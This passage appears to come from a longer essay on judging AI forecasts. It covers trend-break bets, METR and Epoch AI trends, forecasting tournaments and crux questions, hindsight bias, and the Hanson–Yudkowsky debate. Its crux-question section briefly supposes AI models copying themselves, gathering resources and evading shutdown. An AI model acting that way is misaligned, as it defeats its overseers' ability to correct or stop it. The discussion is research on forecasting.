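The researchers looked for trends that might contain jumps, so ten in 38 is too high a rate for a typical technology. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to correct for this and still got 24%. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, argued for a much lower figure for AI, perhaps 5%. He said that the field was sixty years old, so people had probably already made the easy discoveries, and that nothing in it resembled the new physics behind nuclear weapons. He added that predicting a break near human-level ability is a narrower claim than predicting one somewhere on the curve. These figures all cover a technology's whole history, so they don't directly give the chance of a break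 next year.

Rob Bensinger questioned whether ships and bridges were relevant, since the impact of the first AGI will depend on how intelligence works. Ajeya Cotra answered that the survey addresses the more general question of how often, when many people are already working hard to improve something, one of them finds an idea far better than everyone else's. That is relevant to AI if companies are already trying the approach that leads to AGI, and much less relevant if they are neglecting it.

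Christiano's ten-quantity bet counted the years in which a quantity changed four times as much as in any previous year. A translation score that had never risen by more than three points in a year would need to rise by twelve in one year to count. The list would have to exclude scores near their maximum, because a test on which AI already gets 95% has no room for a jump. Cotra suggested a similar bet on how many of a basket of benchmarks would break upwards within two or three years. Yudkowsky was nervous about how Christiano would define a break. He also expected that he and Christiano would both look up how often breaks had happened and arrive at the same probability.

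Another format is to predict which of two events will come first. The order can distinguish the views even if neither person knows the dates. Yudkowsky asked Christiano for the least impressive feat he thought AI would not manage before the world economy had doubled over a four-year period. Christiano mentioned an AI that could carry out, without human help, the kind of machine learning experiments researchers did in 2020. He also mentioned an AI that had little economic value but could pass a rigorous *Turing test*, in which a capable judge tries to tell the machine from a person. If either arrived while the economy was growing at its usual pace, Christiano would have been wrong. The Turing test wouldn't have helped Yudkowsky much, however, because he didn't expect AI to pass it before the world ended either.

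Dan would earn the most credit by naming the trend that will break and explaining why. A LessWrong commenter with views close to Yudkowsky's gave an example from economics. In data from the 1960s, lower unemployment consistently went with higher inflation, a trade-off called the Phillips curve. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued from theory that the trade-off would fail, and in the recession of 1973–75 unemployment and inflation rose together. The commenter made a similar prediction about biology. He thought the main diseases of ageing share a cause, and he was willing to bet that the lifespan that researchers can achieve in mice will jump when somebody fixes that cause.

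### Two AI trends that sped up

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a *time horizon* for each leading model. This is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. Between 2019 and 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that since 2024 it had doubled every 89 days. Later estimates of the doubling time are a little longer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly four months, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires 80% success.

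Over two years, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows about elevenfold, while one that doubles every four months grows 64-fold. A forecast that extended the seven-month trend would have been too low by a factor of about six.

Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, shows a similar change. According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. That implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

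Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky could have named these measures in 2021, because METR and Epoch AI hadn't invented them yet. Both organisations later added data for earlier years, so Gita can't claim much credit for how smooth those years look.

Both men had said things that loosely fit the acceleration. Christiano expected growth to speed up in stages, with world output doubling over eight years before it doubled over two. For AI, he sketched doublings that take a year each until AI takes over the research, then six months, then three. Yudkowsky expected AI to cross the range of human ability faster and faster, with more upward breaks in general. But neither attached a probability to a speed-up around 2024, so no one can compute a likelihood ratio. Yudkowsky had worried in 2021 that both men would be able to claim the same trend in this way.

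Whether a faster exponential counts as a break depends on the rule. Doubling every four months means three doublings a year, compared with about 1.7 before. That is 1.75 times as fast, well short of fourfold, and the index's pace also less than doubled. But a horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, so each year's gain in minutes is eight times the previous year's. If the bet were written in minutes instead of doublings, even a steady trend would count as a break every year.

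The participants in the 2021 conversations had described a better criterion. Carl Shulman, a researcher who shares much of Christiano's outlook, said that Yudkowsky's view would look right if graphs of AI performance on programming or hard mathematics showed huge kinks. The kinks would have to come from a single discovery with much more impact than the *transformer*, the network design behind the GPT models, rather than from bigger inputs. Yudkowsky agreed that this was much more likely on his view. Christiano likewise said that a big break in the relation between a model's size and its performance would be significant evidence.

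METR and Epoch AI plot their results against time, so their lines would also bend if companies started spending faster. A new method may have contributed. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and other companies soon built their own. Dan could say this discovery bent the line. Gita could reply that it raised the pace by less than a factor of two, and that progress then continued steadily at the new rate. To separate the effect of the method from that of the spending, someone would have to plot performance against the computing power that went into each model. Until then, the speed-up is evidence against forecasting only by extending trend lines, but hardly any evidence for or against a sharp break at some higher level of ability.

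The same two series could still settle future bets, but METR said in May 2026 that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a length the best models had already reached. Epoch AI's index still works, but to meet the fourfold rule it would have to gain about 60 points in a year, and it gained only about 41 in the three and a half years after GPT-4. Gita and Dan might both put the chance of a 60-point gain at 1%. They would learn more by betting on a 30-point gain, which is twice the recent pace, provided that they wrote down their probabilities first.

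## What forecasting tournaments found when they looked for near-term tests

Yudkowsky and Christiano never wrote down enough probabilities for anyone to compare their views. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, got 169 people to write down probabilities in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Eighty were superforecasters and 89 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other threats to humanity. The tournament lasted from June to October and had 172 questions, some about the next two years and some about 2100.

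### The tournament of 2022

Participants first made forecasts alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later each superforecaster group merged with an expert group, argued again and submitted new forecasts.

The institute could not pay prizes in 2022 for accurate forecasts about 2100. It instead offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts, as it explained in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. It hoped that skill at predicting other people's forecasts would be an early sign of accuracy about the distant future.

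Experts and superforecasters disagreed about AI more than about any other threat. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Four months of discussion hardly changed these forecasts.

Participants disagreed much less about the near future. The institute found "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between those most and least worried about AI, according to a reader who quoted the results. For instance, the experts' median date for AI winning an olympiad gold medal was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035.

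*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in people who were strongly convinced of AI risk: their long-range forecasts were particularly extreme, but their short-range ones weren't. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, and do so more freely when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. That may be right, but someone like Dan, who expects ordinary years before a sharp break, would show the same pattern.

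Practical problems also help explain why few people changed their minds. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One participant said his team consisted of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another kept wishing for a video call. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before and had too little time to absorb them.

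The experts weren't a representative sample of their professions either. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Estimates of very small probabilities can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, their estimates were six orders of magnitude lower. The effect is probably smaller for superforecasters, who have more practice with probabilities, but nobody had measured it.

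### Which forecasts held up by 2025

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. In September the institute published the scores and summarised them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Four of the questions concerned AI results that surprised both groups, including results on MATH, MMLU (a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (a set of questions about long passages of text). The table gives the probability each group had put on what happened.

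| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four results were independent, the likelihood ratio in the experts' favour would be

(21.4 / 9.3) × (25 / 7.2) × (43.5 / 20.1) × (8.6 / 2.3) ≈ 65

or about 6 bits. But they weren't independent, because better language models raised the scores on all four. If they all came from a single surprise, the experts earned somewhere between 1.1 and 1.9 bits, which is between about 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

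The experts did not do better overall. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. Experts did worse on green technology, where they overestimated progress by more than superforecasters did. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000.

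One simple explanation for the results in AI and carbon capture is that people who work on a technology expect it to advance faster than outsiders do. AI did advance faster than outsiders expected, but carbon capture did not. An AI expert who beat the superforecasters on the MATH benchmark may have understood language models better, or may just have had an insider's usual optimism about a field that happened to advance quickly.

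Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

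Forecasters had made similar errors about AI before. In 2021, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of several benchmarks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on MATH so badly that the actual score fell in the far tail of their predictions. By the second year, the machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress. This fits Kahneman and Klein's account of how people learn, since the researchers had clear feedback and enough background to interpret it.

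Later forecasts were more accurate. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI found one large error in the median forecasts, which underestimated scores on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, by 20 percentage points. Some forecasters who guessed too low had expected AI companies not to publish high scores, because a high score would suggest that a model could attack computer systems. They may have understood the technology well enough but misjudged what the companies would publish.

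### Accuracy and worry about AI

The institute then tested whether people who forecast well in the short run hold different views about the long run. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

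Within the tournament, forecasters' records didn't correlate with their estimates of AI risk. This weakens the argument of people who aren't worried about AI, who often cite the superforecasters' low estimates and add that superforecasters have the best records. Worried experts can't use the scores to support their higher estimates either.

But a missing correlation in these data is weak evidence that there is no connection. Thirty-eight questions measure skill poorly, especially when the safest answer to many of them was that nothing would happen. Suppose that the true correlation between skill and worry is 0.3, and that only 30% of the variation in scores reflects skill, the rest being luck. Then the correlation in the data would be about

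0.3 × √0.30 ≈ 0.16

With 100 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.2 to be statistically significant, so the institute would probably have missed a moderate connection.

A participant's accuracy score also depends partly on her forecasts about hydrogen and bioweapons, which may have little to do with her understanding of AI. On the four AI results, the group with the higher estimates of AI risk clearly did better, but anyone who expected fast progress had an advantage on all four. Such a person will tend to give a higher risk by 2100 simply because powerful AI would have more years in which to go wrong. She could be right about the speed of progress without knowing whether the systems will be dangerous.

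Worried and unworried people also agreed about the near future. If their forecasts for 2024 are nearly the same, their scores will be too, and the correlation between worry and accuracy will be close to zero whichever group is right about 2100.

Two other pieces of evidence point in opposite directions. In the tournament, people who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. They may have had better judgement in general. But most participants gave low estimates, so someone with a low estimate could also have predicted well by assuming, as people often do, that others agreed with her. On the other side, a commenter on the institute's announcement noted that forecasters who had done especially well in Scott Alexander's yearly contests gave higher estimates of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster. He listed the forecasting group Samotsvety,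 the Metaculus community and perhaps one individual. Thirteen Samotsvety forecasters had put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, if no earlier catastrophe intervened. The commenter warned that his sample was tiny and that he shared these forecasters' opinion.

More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts gave it 9%. If he has, the result would favour the experts by 9 to 1, though their figure came from only five people.

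### How 22 people looked for crux questions

The tournament's organisers had chosen its questions themselves, and most of those questions did not separate the two sides. In April and May 2023 the institute instead brought together people who disagreed about AI and asked them to find forecasting questions whose answers would change their views on the larger dispute. These are called *crux questions*.

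*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents agree beforehand on what evidence would move each of them. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists expected to put it above 10%. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and had to summarise that person's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

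The larger dispute was whether AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that left humanity with fewer than a million people, or with almost no economy, for at least a million years. At the start, the median estimate was 0.10% among sceptics and 25% among concerned participants. At the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The sceptics had little to do with the fall to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

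By the end, each side understood the other well enough to state its best arguments accurately, but they still disagreed by a factor of more than a hundred. Scott Alexander's explanation for the first tournament therefore doesn't work well for this one.

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for crux questions. Every two weeks the organisers turned about eleven of these into questions, for a total of 33 quick questions, and participants spent ten minutes on each. The organisers wrote fuller resolution criteria for four of the most promising topics, and participants spent about an hour on each of those. All but one would resolve by 2030. For every question, participants estimated the probability of a yes and the probability of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The organisers then calculated the implied probability of catastrophe if the answer was no.

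### What a crux question is worth

A question is worth little if the answer wouldn't change anyone's mind, or if everyone already knows the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two in a measure called *value of information*. In their example, Alice puts catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and says that her estimate of catastrophe would then be 28%. For her numbers to be consistent, it must fall to about 15.7% if this doesn't happen:

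0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%

The value of the question is the number of bits she expects her new forecast to earn over her old one once the century is over. Those bits come to

0.35 × [0.28 log₂(0.28/0.20) + 0.72 log₂(0.72/0.80)] + 0.65 × [0.157 log₂(0.157/0.20) + 0.843 log₂(0.843/0.80)] ≈ 0.015

The best possible question would settle whether the catastrophe happens, which would give her 0.72 bits of information. This question gives her about 2% of that.

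A question with a value of 2% was considered good. The best question for the concerned group as a whole had a value of 2.4%, and the best for the sceptics had a value of 1.2%. If each participant could instead choose their own best question, the median value was about 5% for the concerned group and 10% for the sceptics.

A second measure, *value of discrimination*, is how much closer two people expect their forecasts to be after they learn the answer to a question. In an ideal case, one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the other at 40%, but both agree that it is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely otherwise. They disagree only about whether the growth will come, so nearly all of their disagreement will disappear when 2030 arrives. No question in the study came close to this.

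### One crux worked through

The best question for bringing the two sides together concerned METR, then called ARC Evals. It asked whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and evade attempts to switch them off "in the wild". These are the median answers:

| | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
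| Chance of a yes | 25% | 1% |
| Risk of catastrophe by 2100 after a yes | 25% | 1% |
| Risk of catastrophe by 2100 after a no | 22.78% | 0.10% |

A yes to this question would multiply the typical sceptic's estimate by ten, but she puts the chance of a yes at only 1%. The typical concerned participant thinks a yes is quite likely, but it would hardly change her estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant by how much the question was expected to narrow the gap between their estimates. For the median pair, the expected gap fell from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

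The medians in the table come from different people, so combining them gives only a rough picture, but it is an informative one. A typical sceptic's present estimate is

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.10% ≈ 0.11%

By Bayes' rule, the chance she gives to a yes in a world where AI does cause a catastrophe by 2100 is

(0.01 × 0.01) / 0.0011 ≈ 9%

So she thinks there is about a 91% chance that METR will have reported no such thing by 2030, even if the catastrophe is coming. The same calculation for the concerned participant gives 27% if the catastrophe is coming and 24% if it isn't, so she expects nearly the same result on this question either way.

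The participants had strong reasons to look for a question that would prove them right, but by their own estimates, the best one they found only weakly distinguishes between the two futures. This finding bears directly on whether an insight about superhuman systems should show up in near-term predictions.

The same question would be a much better test of which group forecasts more accurately. A yes would favour the concerned group by a likelihood ratio of 0.25 / 0.01, or 25 to 1, while a no would favour the sceptics by only 0.99 / 0.75, or about 1.3 to 1. After a yes, an outsider might reasonably trust the concerned group more about AI in the 2030s, but that would be the indirect route, which works only if the group's skill extends to superhuman systems.

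She should also be careful with the 25%. Participants had earlier answered a slightly different version of the question in ten minutes, and the concerned group's median was 40%. The sceptics said 1% both times, so on the earlier figures a yes would have favoured the concerned group by 40 to 1.

### Why so little of the gap depends on 2030

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't also think she is likely to become worried soon. If she saw more than a one-in-ten chance of her estimate rising to 1% or more, it would already have to be above 0.1%. Any outcome that could shock her must therefore seem very unlikely to her now.

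The groups differed mainly about what happens after 2030. They agreed that AI would probably surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median estimates of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. When the organisers asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, such as the loss of half the population or widespread misery, the estimates were close, at 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics.

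Many of the questions people usually argue about were not useful as cruxes. The median person in each group would not change their estimate if American economic growth averaged 4% a year until 2030, or if AI wrote published review articles and best-selling apps on its own. The wording of the questions may partly explain this. Both groups thought it important whether AIs tend to seek power and resist shutdown, but a question about four published demonstrations of this behaviour was not useful to either group. One participant said it would be too easy to demonstrate, and another said the answer depended entirely on who was judging.

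The 5% figure also applies to only one question at a time. Participants never said how they would react to several surprising events together, which might close more of the gap. But the values of separate questions shouldn't be added up, because if an AI can evade shutdown, several of the other answers are probably more likely too.

In its summary of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would bring them much closer, since otherwise they would already disagree less. That doesn't follow if they expect different answers to the question, as in the ideal case above. But it is a fair guess about people who have spent two months looking for such a question.

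### Changing your mind when your friends do

For each group, the most valuable question that would resolve by 2030 was about other people's opinions. The concerned group's best question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Ngo, would say they had halved their estimates of catastrophe. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, but the sceptics' estimates wouldn't change. The sceptics' best question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would, in 2030, put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more. If so, the median sceptic's estimate would move to 1%.

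Participants may be deferring to their friends, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that they trust their peers to notice important new evidence. We would expect the same trust from someone with an unshareable insight, because she can't say which observation would change her mind but thinks that others with the same training would recognise it. But if the five researchers all rely on the same intuition, an outsider learns as little from their agreement as Goldman's novice does from the agreement of a guru's followers.

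Rosenberg and colleagues wonder how much of the disagreement comes from explicit arguments and how much from worldviews that are hard to put into words. The sceptics distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. An outsider cannot use questions about 2030 to determine which starting point suits superhuman systems.

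The institute has since set up a standing group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, described in *Introducing LEAP*. One of the panel's questions shows that resolution criteria can also depend on opinion. It asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched reality. The panel's average answer was 23%, which the institute first presented as the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected its wording after readers objected.

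The difference matters for scoring. One expert might answer 23% because she sees a 23% chance of a world so changed that every panellist calls progress rapid. Another might give the same answer because he is sure that progress will be middling and that about a quarter of the panel will exaggerate it. To compare their forecasts, the institute would need each expert to give a probability for every possible share of panellists calling progress rapid.

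In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the institute again found similar near-term expectations among groups that one might expect to differ. Economists gave a 61% chance that AI progress by 2030 would be moderate or rapid, AI experts 62%, superforecasters 55% and the general public 59%. Yet the economists didn't expect a major departure from the usual economic trends. Someone who forecast explosive growth could accept their 61% and still disagree sharply with them about how that progress would affect the economy.

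## Predictions claimed afterwards and predictions registered beforehand

The tournament participants wrote down probabilities, and the organisers later compared them with what happened. Most people who claim an insight about AI have no such record. Instead, they point to things they said years ago and argue that events have proved them right. In his 2021 argument with Christiano, for example, Yudkowsky claimed that, judging by how history went, "I came off better than Robin Hanson in our FOOM debate", which took place in 2008.

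Someone who claims afterwards that events proved her right may be correct, but her claim is weaker evidence than a *preregistered prediction*, one published with its probability and resolution criteria before anyone knows the outcome. This is because she decides afterwards which of her statements to count, what they meant, and whether events match them.

### Why records look better in memory

Before President Nixon visited Beijing and Moscow in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. After the trips, they asked the students to recall their answers. If students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. In another experiment, Fischhoff had people read about a little-known war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal.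 He told different groups different endings, then asked everyone to estimate the chance of each ending as if they didn't know the result. People rated an ending as more likely if he had told them it was the true one.

*Hindsight bias* can make a person sincerely misremember what she expected. It also affects critics, who may feel that a mistake was obvious at the time even though hardly anybody noticed it.

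People also remember some statements and forget others. Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, argued that Yudkowsky had no forecasting record worth boasting about, and readers replied with examples. One recalled a party in March 2005 where Yudkowsky said that a program beating Go champions would be a sign of real progress towards AGI. The reader counted this as a successful prediction but had not written it down until then. Another reported that Yudkowsky bought shares on 23 March 2020, the day the stock market reached its low for the year. A third pointed to a public register that listed two bets Yudkowsky had lost and none he had won. All three may be accurate, but nobody has a complete list of the predictions Yudkowsky made at parties or the shares he bought.

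Suppose a man with no insight makes thirty guesses, each with a 50% chance of being right. About fifteen come true, and an admirer remembers six of them. An outsider who takes those six for his whole record will calculate that he had only a one in 64 chance of getting them all right by luck.

Vague wording causes a different problem, because it lets forecasters defend a prediction whatever happens. In 1951, American intelligence analysts reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who supervised the report, later asked the analysts what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed to the same sentence. They could all have claimed to have predicted the attack if it had come, and when it didn't, they could all say they had only called it possible.

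Even a clear forecast leaves room for excuses. In the study of political experts that he published in 2005, Tetlock described seven defences that experts used when their forecasts failed:

- The conditions that the forecast assumed never held.
- An outside shock intervened.
- The event almost happened.
- It will still happen, and only the timing was off.
- Politics is too unpredictable for one result to mean much.
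- It was the right mistake to make, because underestimating the danger would have been worse.
- Unlikely things sometimes happen.

Any of these can be true. In 1995, Quebec voted against independence by 50.6% to 49.4%, so an expert who had predicted the break-up of Canada was almost right. But experts whose forecasts succeeded seldom volunteered that they had almost been wrong, and reconsidering only the failed forecasts makes everyone's record look better.

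Yudkowsky explains that his 2008 argument about self-improvement was correct but that something more boring happened first, which resembles the first two defences. The timing defence is especially convenient for someone who says she can foresee where AI will end up but not when it will get there. It is reasonable if she said beforehand that she didn't know the date, but if she named a date and drops it after missing it, she is changing her prediction.

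### Does predicting a fact count for more than fitting it?

Philosophers use *accommodation* to mean building a theory to fit facts the theorist already knows. They have long disagreed about whether a theory gains more support from a fact it predicted than from one it accommodated. It is hard to see why prediction should count for more, since the logical relation between a theory and a fact doesn't depend on when anyone learned the fact.

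Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober proposed an answer in 2004, using two imaginary scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator. Penny forms a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie sees all the data before forming hers. Hitchcock and Sober argued that Penny's success matters because it is evidence that she hasn't *overfitted*, or adjusted her theory so closely to past data that it also fits its chance features.

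For example, suppose someone measures a quantity in five successive years and gets 2.1, 3.9, 6.2, 7.8 and 10.1. A straight line comes close to all five points and gives 12.0 for the sixth year. A curve with five adjustable coefficients goes exactly through every point, but it gives

5 × 10.1 − 10 × 7.8 + 10 × 6.2 − 5 × 3.9 + 2.1 = 17.1

If the sixth measurement is 12.2, the line was the better theory, even though the curve fitted the known data perfectly.

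In their account, prediction has no special value in itself. If Annie shows her method and it penalises unnecessary complexity, an outsider has no reason to prefer Penny's theory, and might prefer Annie's because she used more data. Prediction is most valuable when nobody can inspect how the theorist reached the theory, as with an unshareable insight. A listener can't check whether Yudkowsky's sense of how minds work is more like the straight line or the flexible curve, so she learns little from his ability to explain the past.

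### What Hanson and Yudkowsky said in 2008

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects Hanson and Yudkowsky's blog posts and later material in more than 700 pages. Yudkowsky thought the runaway improvement he predicted would take weeks or hours. Hanson mainly objected to the idea that it would happen in one place, with a single project leaving the rest of the world behind.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also debated on stage in 2011. The motion, according to *Debating Yudkowsky* (Hanson, 2011), was that the first to achieve an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson called this a win, though he had also lost seven votes, and added that contrarians usually win such debates.

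Nobody can settle that motion yet, so people have instead judged the two men by other remarks they made during the debate. In 2023 a LessWrong user scored a number of these remarks from the book by asking which man's view would have left a believer more surprised by the following fifteen years. He thought Hanson came out slightly ahead, but other readers drew different conclusions from the same passages.

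The computer scientist Douglas Lenat had spent decades on Cyc, a database of common-sense facts entered by hand in a logical notation. Hanson admired its "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration". He expected serious AI projects to import its contents if knowing a lot was anywhere near as important as Lenat thought. He also said AIs able to use Cyc should be feasible well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing. Yudkowsky called most of Cyc "fake knowledge". He suggested replacing all the English names in such a program with random symbols and seeing what it could still do.

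Modern language models learned from ordinary human writing and didn't need Cyc. The 2023 scorer called this a clear win for Yudkowsky, and I agree. But someone determined to defend Hanson could point out that his forecast about importing Cyc was conditional, and that he allowed that other designs might work better. His broader point, that AIs learned slowly because they knew so little, sounds quite good now that companies train models on much of the internet. A critic could also quote Yudkowsky's remark that being able to repeat English statements isn't knowledge, even if you turn the words into tokens, since language models acquired a great deal of knowledge by learning to continue tokenized English text. Yudkowsky was attacking lists of facts that people typed in, but he didn't specify that in the remark.

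In the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, Yudkowsky pictured a "brain in a box in a basement", where a small programming team much like those of the time would reach some new deep insights, combine them with published ones, and build a powerful AI. Hanson thought most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. His example was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing, and he planned to use such tools to build better tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed.

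In the comments under Jotto999's post, Christiano argued that this disagreement had gone badly for Yudkowsky. He said that AI projects now cost billions of dollars, and that the idea that nine people might take over the world looked even less plausible than in 2008. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that OpenAI had perhaps 30 employees when it released GPT-2 and 60 when it released GPT-3. Christiano answered that fewer than ten people had made GPT-2, but that it was very far from taking over the world. Ten months later, another commenter counted 290 names on GPT-4's list of contributors. Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view, but said he had also expected large teams to contribute.

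The two men agreed on most of the facts. They disagreed about whether Yudkowsky deserves credit for his picture when a small team builds an important AI, or only when that AI overpowers everybody else. Nobody needed to separate these two outcomes in 2008, because neither had happened.

Yudkowsky suspected that someone could build a mind roughly as capable as a human's on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996, though he called this a very rough estimate with no real numbers behind it. The estimate fitted his conclusion from evolution that a mind's design matters much more than its computing power. Human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet humans can do vastly more than chimpanzees.

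This is accommodation, since Yudkowsky already knew the facts about brains when he formed the theory. The theory did poorly on new facts. Computing power drove much of the progress after 2012, and the 2023 scorer counted this as Yudkowsky's most important miss. Some readers objected that he had said what was possible, not what people would do. The success of a method that uses a lot of computing power doesn't show that no method could use much less. One of these readers imagined sending the paper that introduced the transformer back to 2008, and thought it would have helped researchers more than a shipment of modern chips, though nobody can test this. The scorer replied that anyone who had believed Yudkowsky would still have been very surprised by how much computing power companies went on to buy.

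Yudkowsky expected AIs to have trouble exchanging knowledge, because two AIs that formed their concepts separately would in effect think in different languages. This would help one project pull ahead. Hanson expected designs to converge, which would make sharing easier. The scorer gave Hanson a clear win, because almost everyone now uses transformers, and engineers routinely adapt a trained network to new tasks or merge two networks by averaging their weights. But one reader gave the win to Yudkowsky, because companies mostly discard their old models and train new ones from scratch. Another pointed out that averaging works only if the two networks shared the early part of their training.

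An overall verdict depends on how much weight each item gets. Suppose a reader thinks the result on Cyc favours Yudkowsky by 10 to 1, and that three other results, all independent, each favour Hanson by 2 to 1. Her combined odds then favour Yudkowsky by 10 to 8. If she changes the odds on each of the three results to 3 to 1, the combined odds favour Hanson by 27 to 10. Either set of numbers seems defensible. Christiano had listed several serious misses by Yudkowsky, but still thought Yudkowsky's 2008 view looked better overall than Hanson's, partly because he found Hanson's forecast that AI would take about 300 years "particularly crazy".

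Hanson had described the problem during the debate. Yudkowsky had posted a list of things the futurist Ray Kurzweil had expected by about 2009, including roads that steer cars on long trips. Hanson replied that to score such forecasts, people need a probability for each item and someone else's forecast of the same items. Without these, he wrote, they can only guess what probabilities the forecaster had in mind. The readers who later scored Hanson and Yudkowsky had to guess in the same way.

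### The four conditions and the objections to them

Jotto999 compares Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps warning that a recession may be coming, says that nobody can predict when, and takes credit each time share prices fall. The post sets four conditions for a forecasting track record:

1. The forecaster registers the predictions beforehand.
2. They are clear enough that people agree on whether each event happened.
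3. They have probabilities, so that people can check the forecaster's calibration.
4. There are enough of them to rule out luck and selective quotation.

Jotto999 originally wrote that Yudkowsky had claimed to have a great track record. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his detailed AI scenarios, objected that the quotations didn't show this, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied".

Yudkowsky defended himself with an example. On 18 April 2022, after Metaculus forecasters had moved their date for a weak form of AGI about five years closer, he complained about having to watch other people change their minds slowly and predictably. He asked what a prediction of their forecast three years later would look like. Less than a month after his complaint, the forecasters had moved the date closer by a similar amount again. He called this a successful advance prediction, "if something of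 a meta one".

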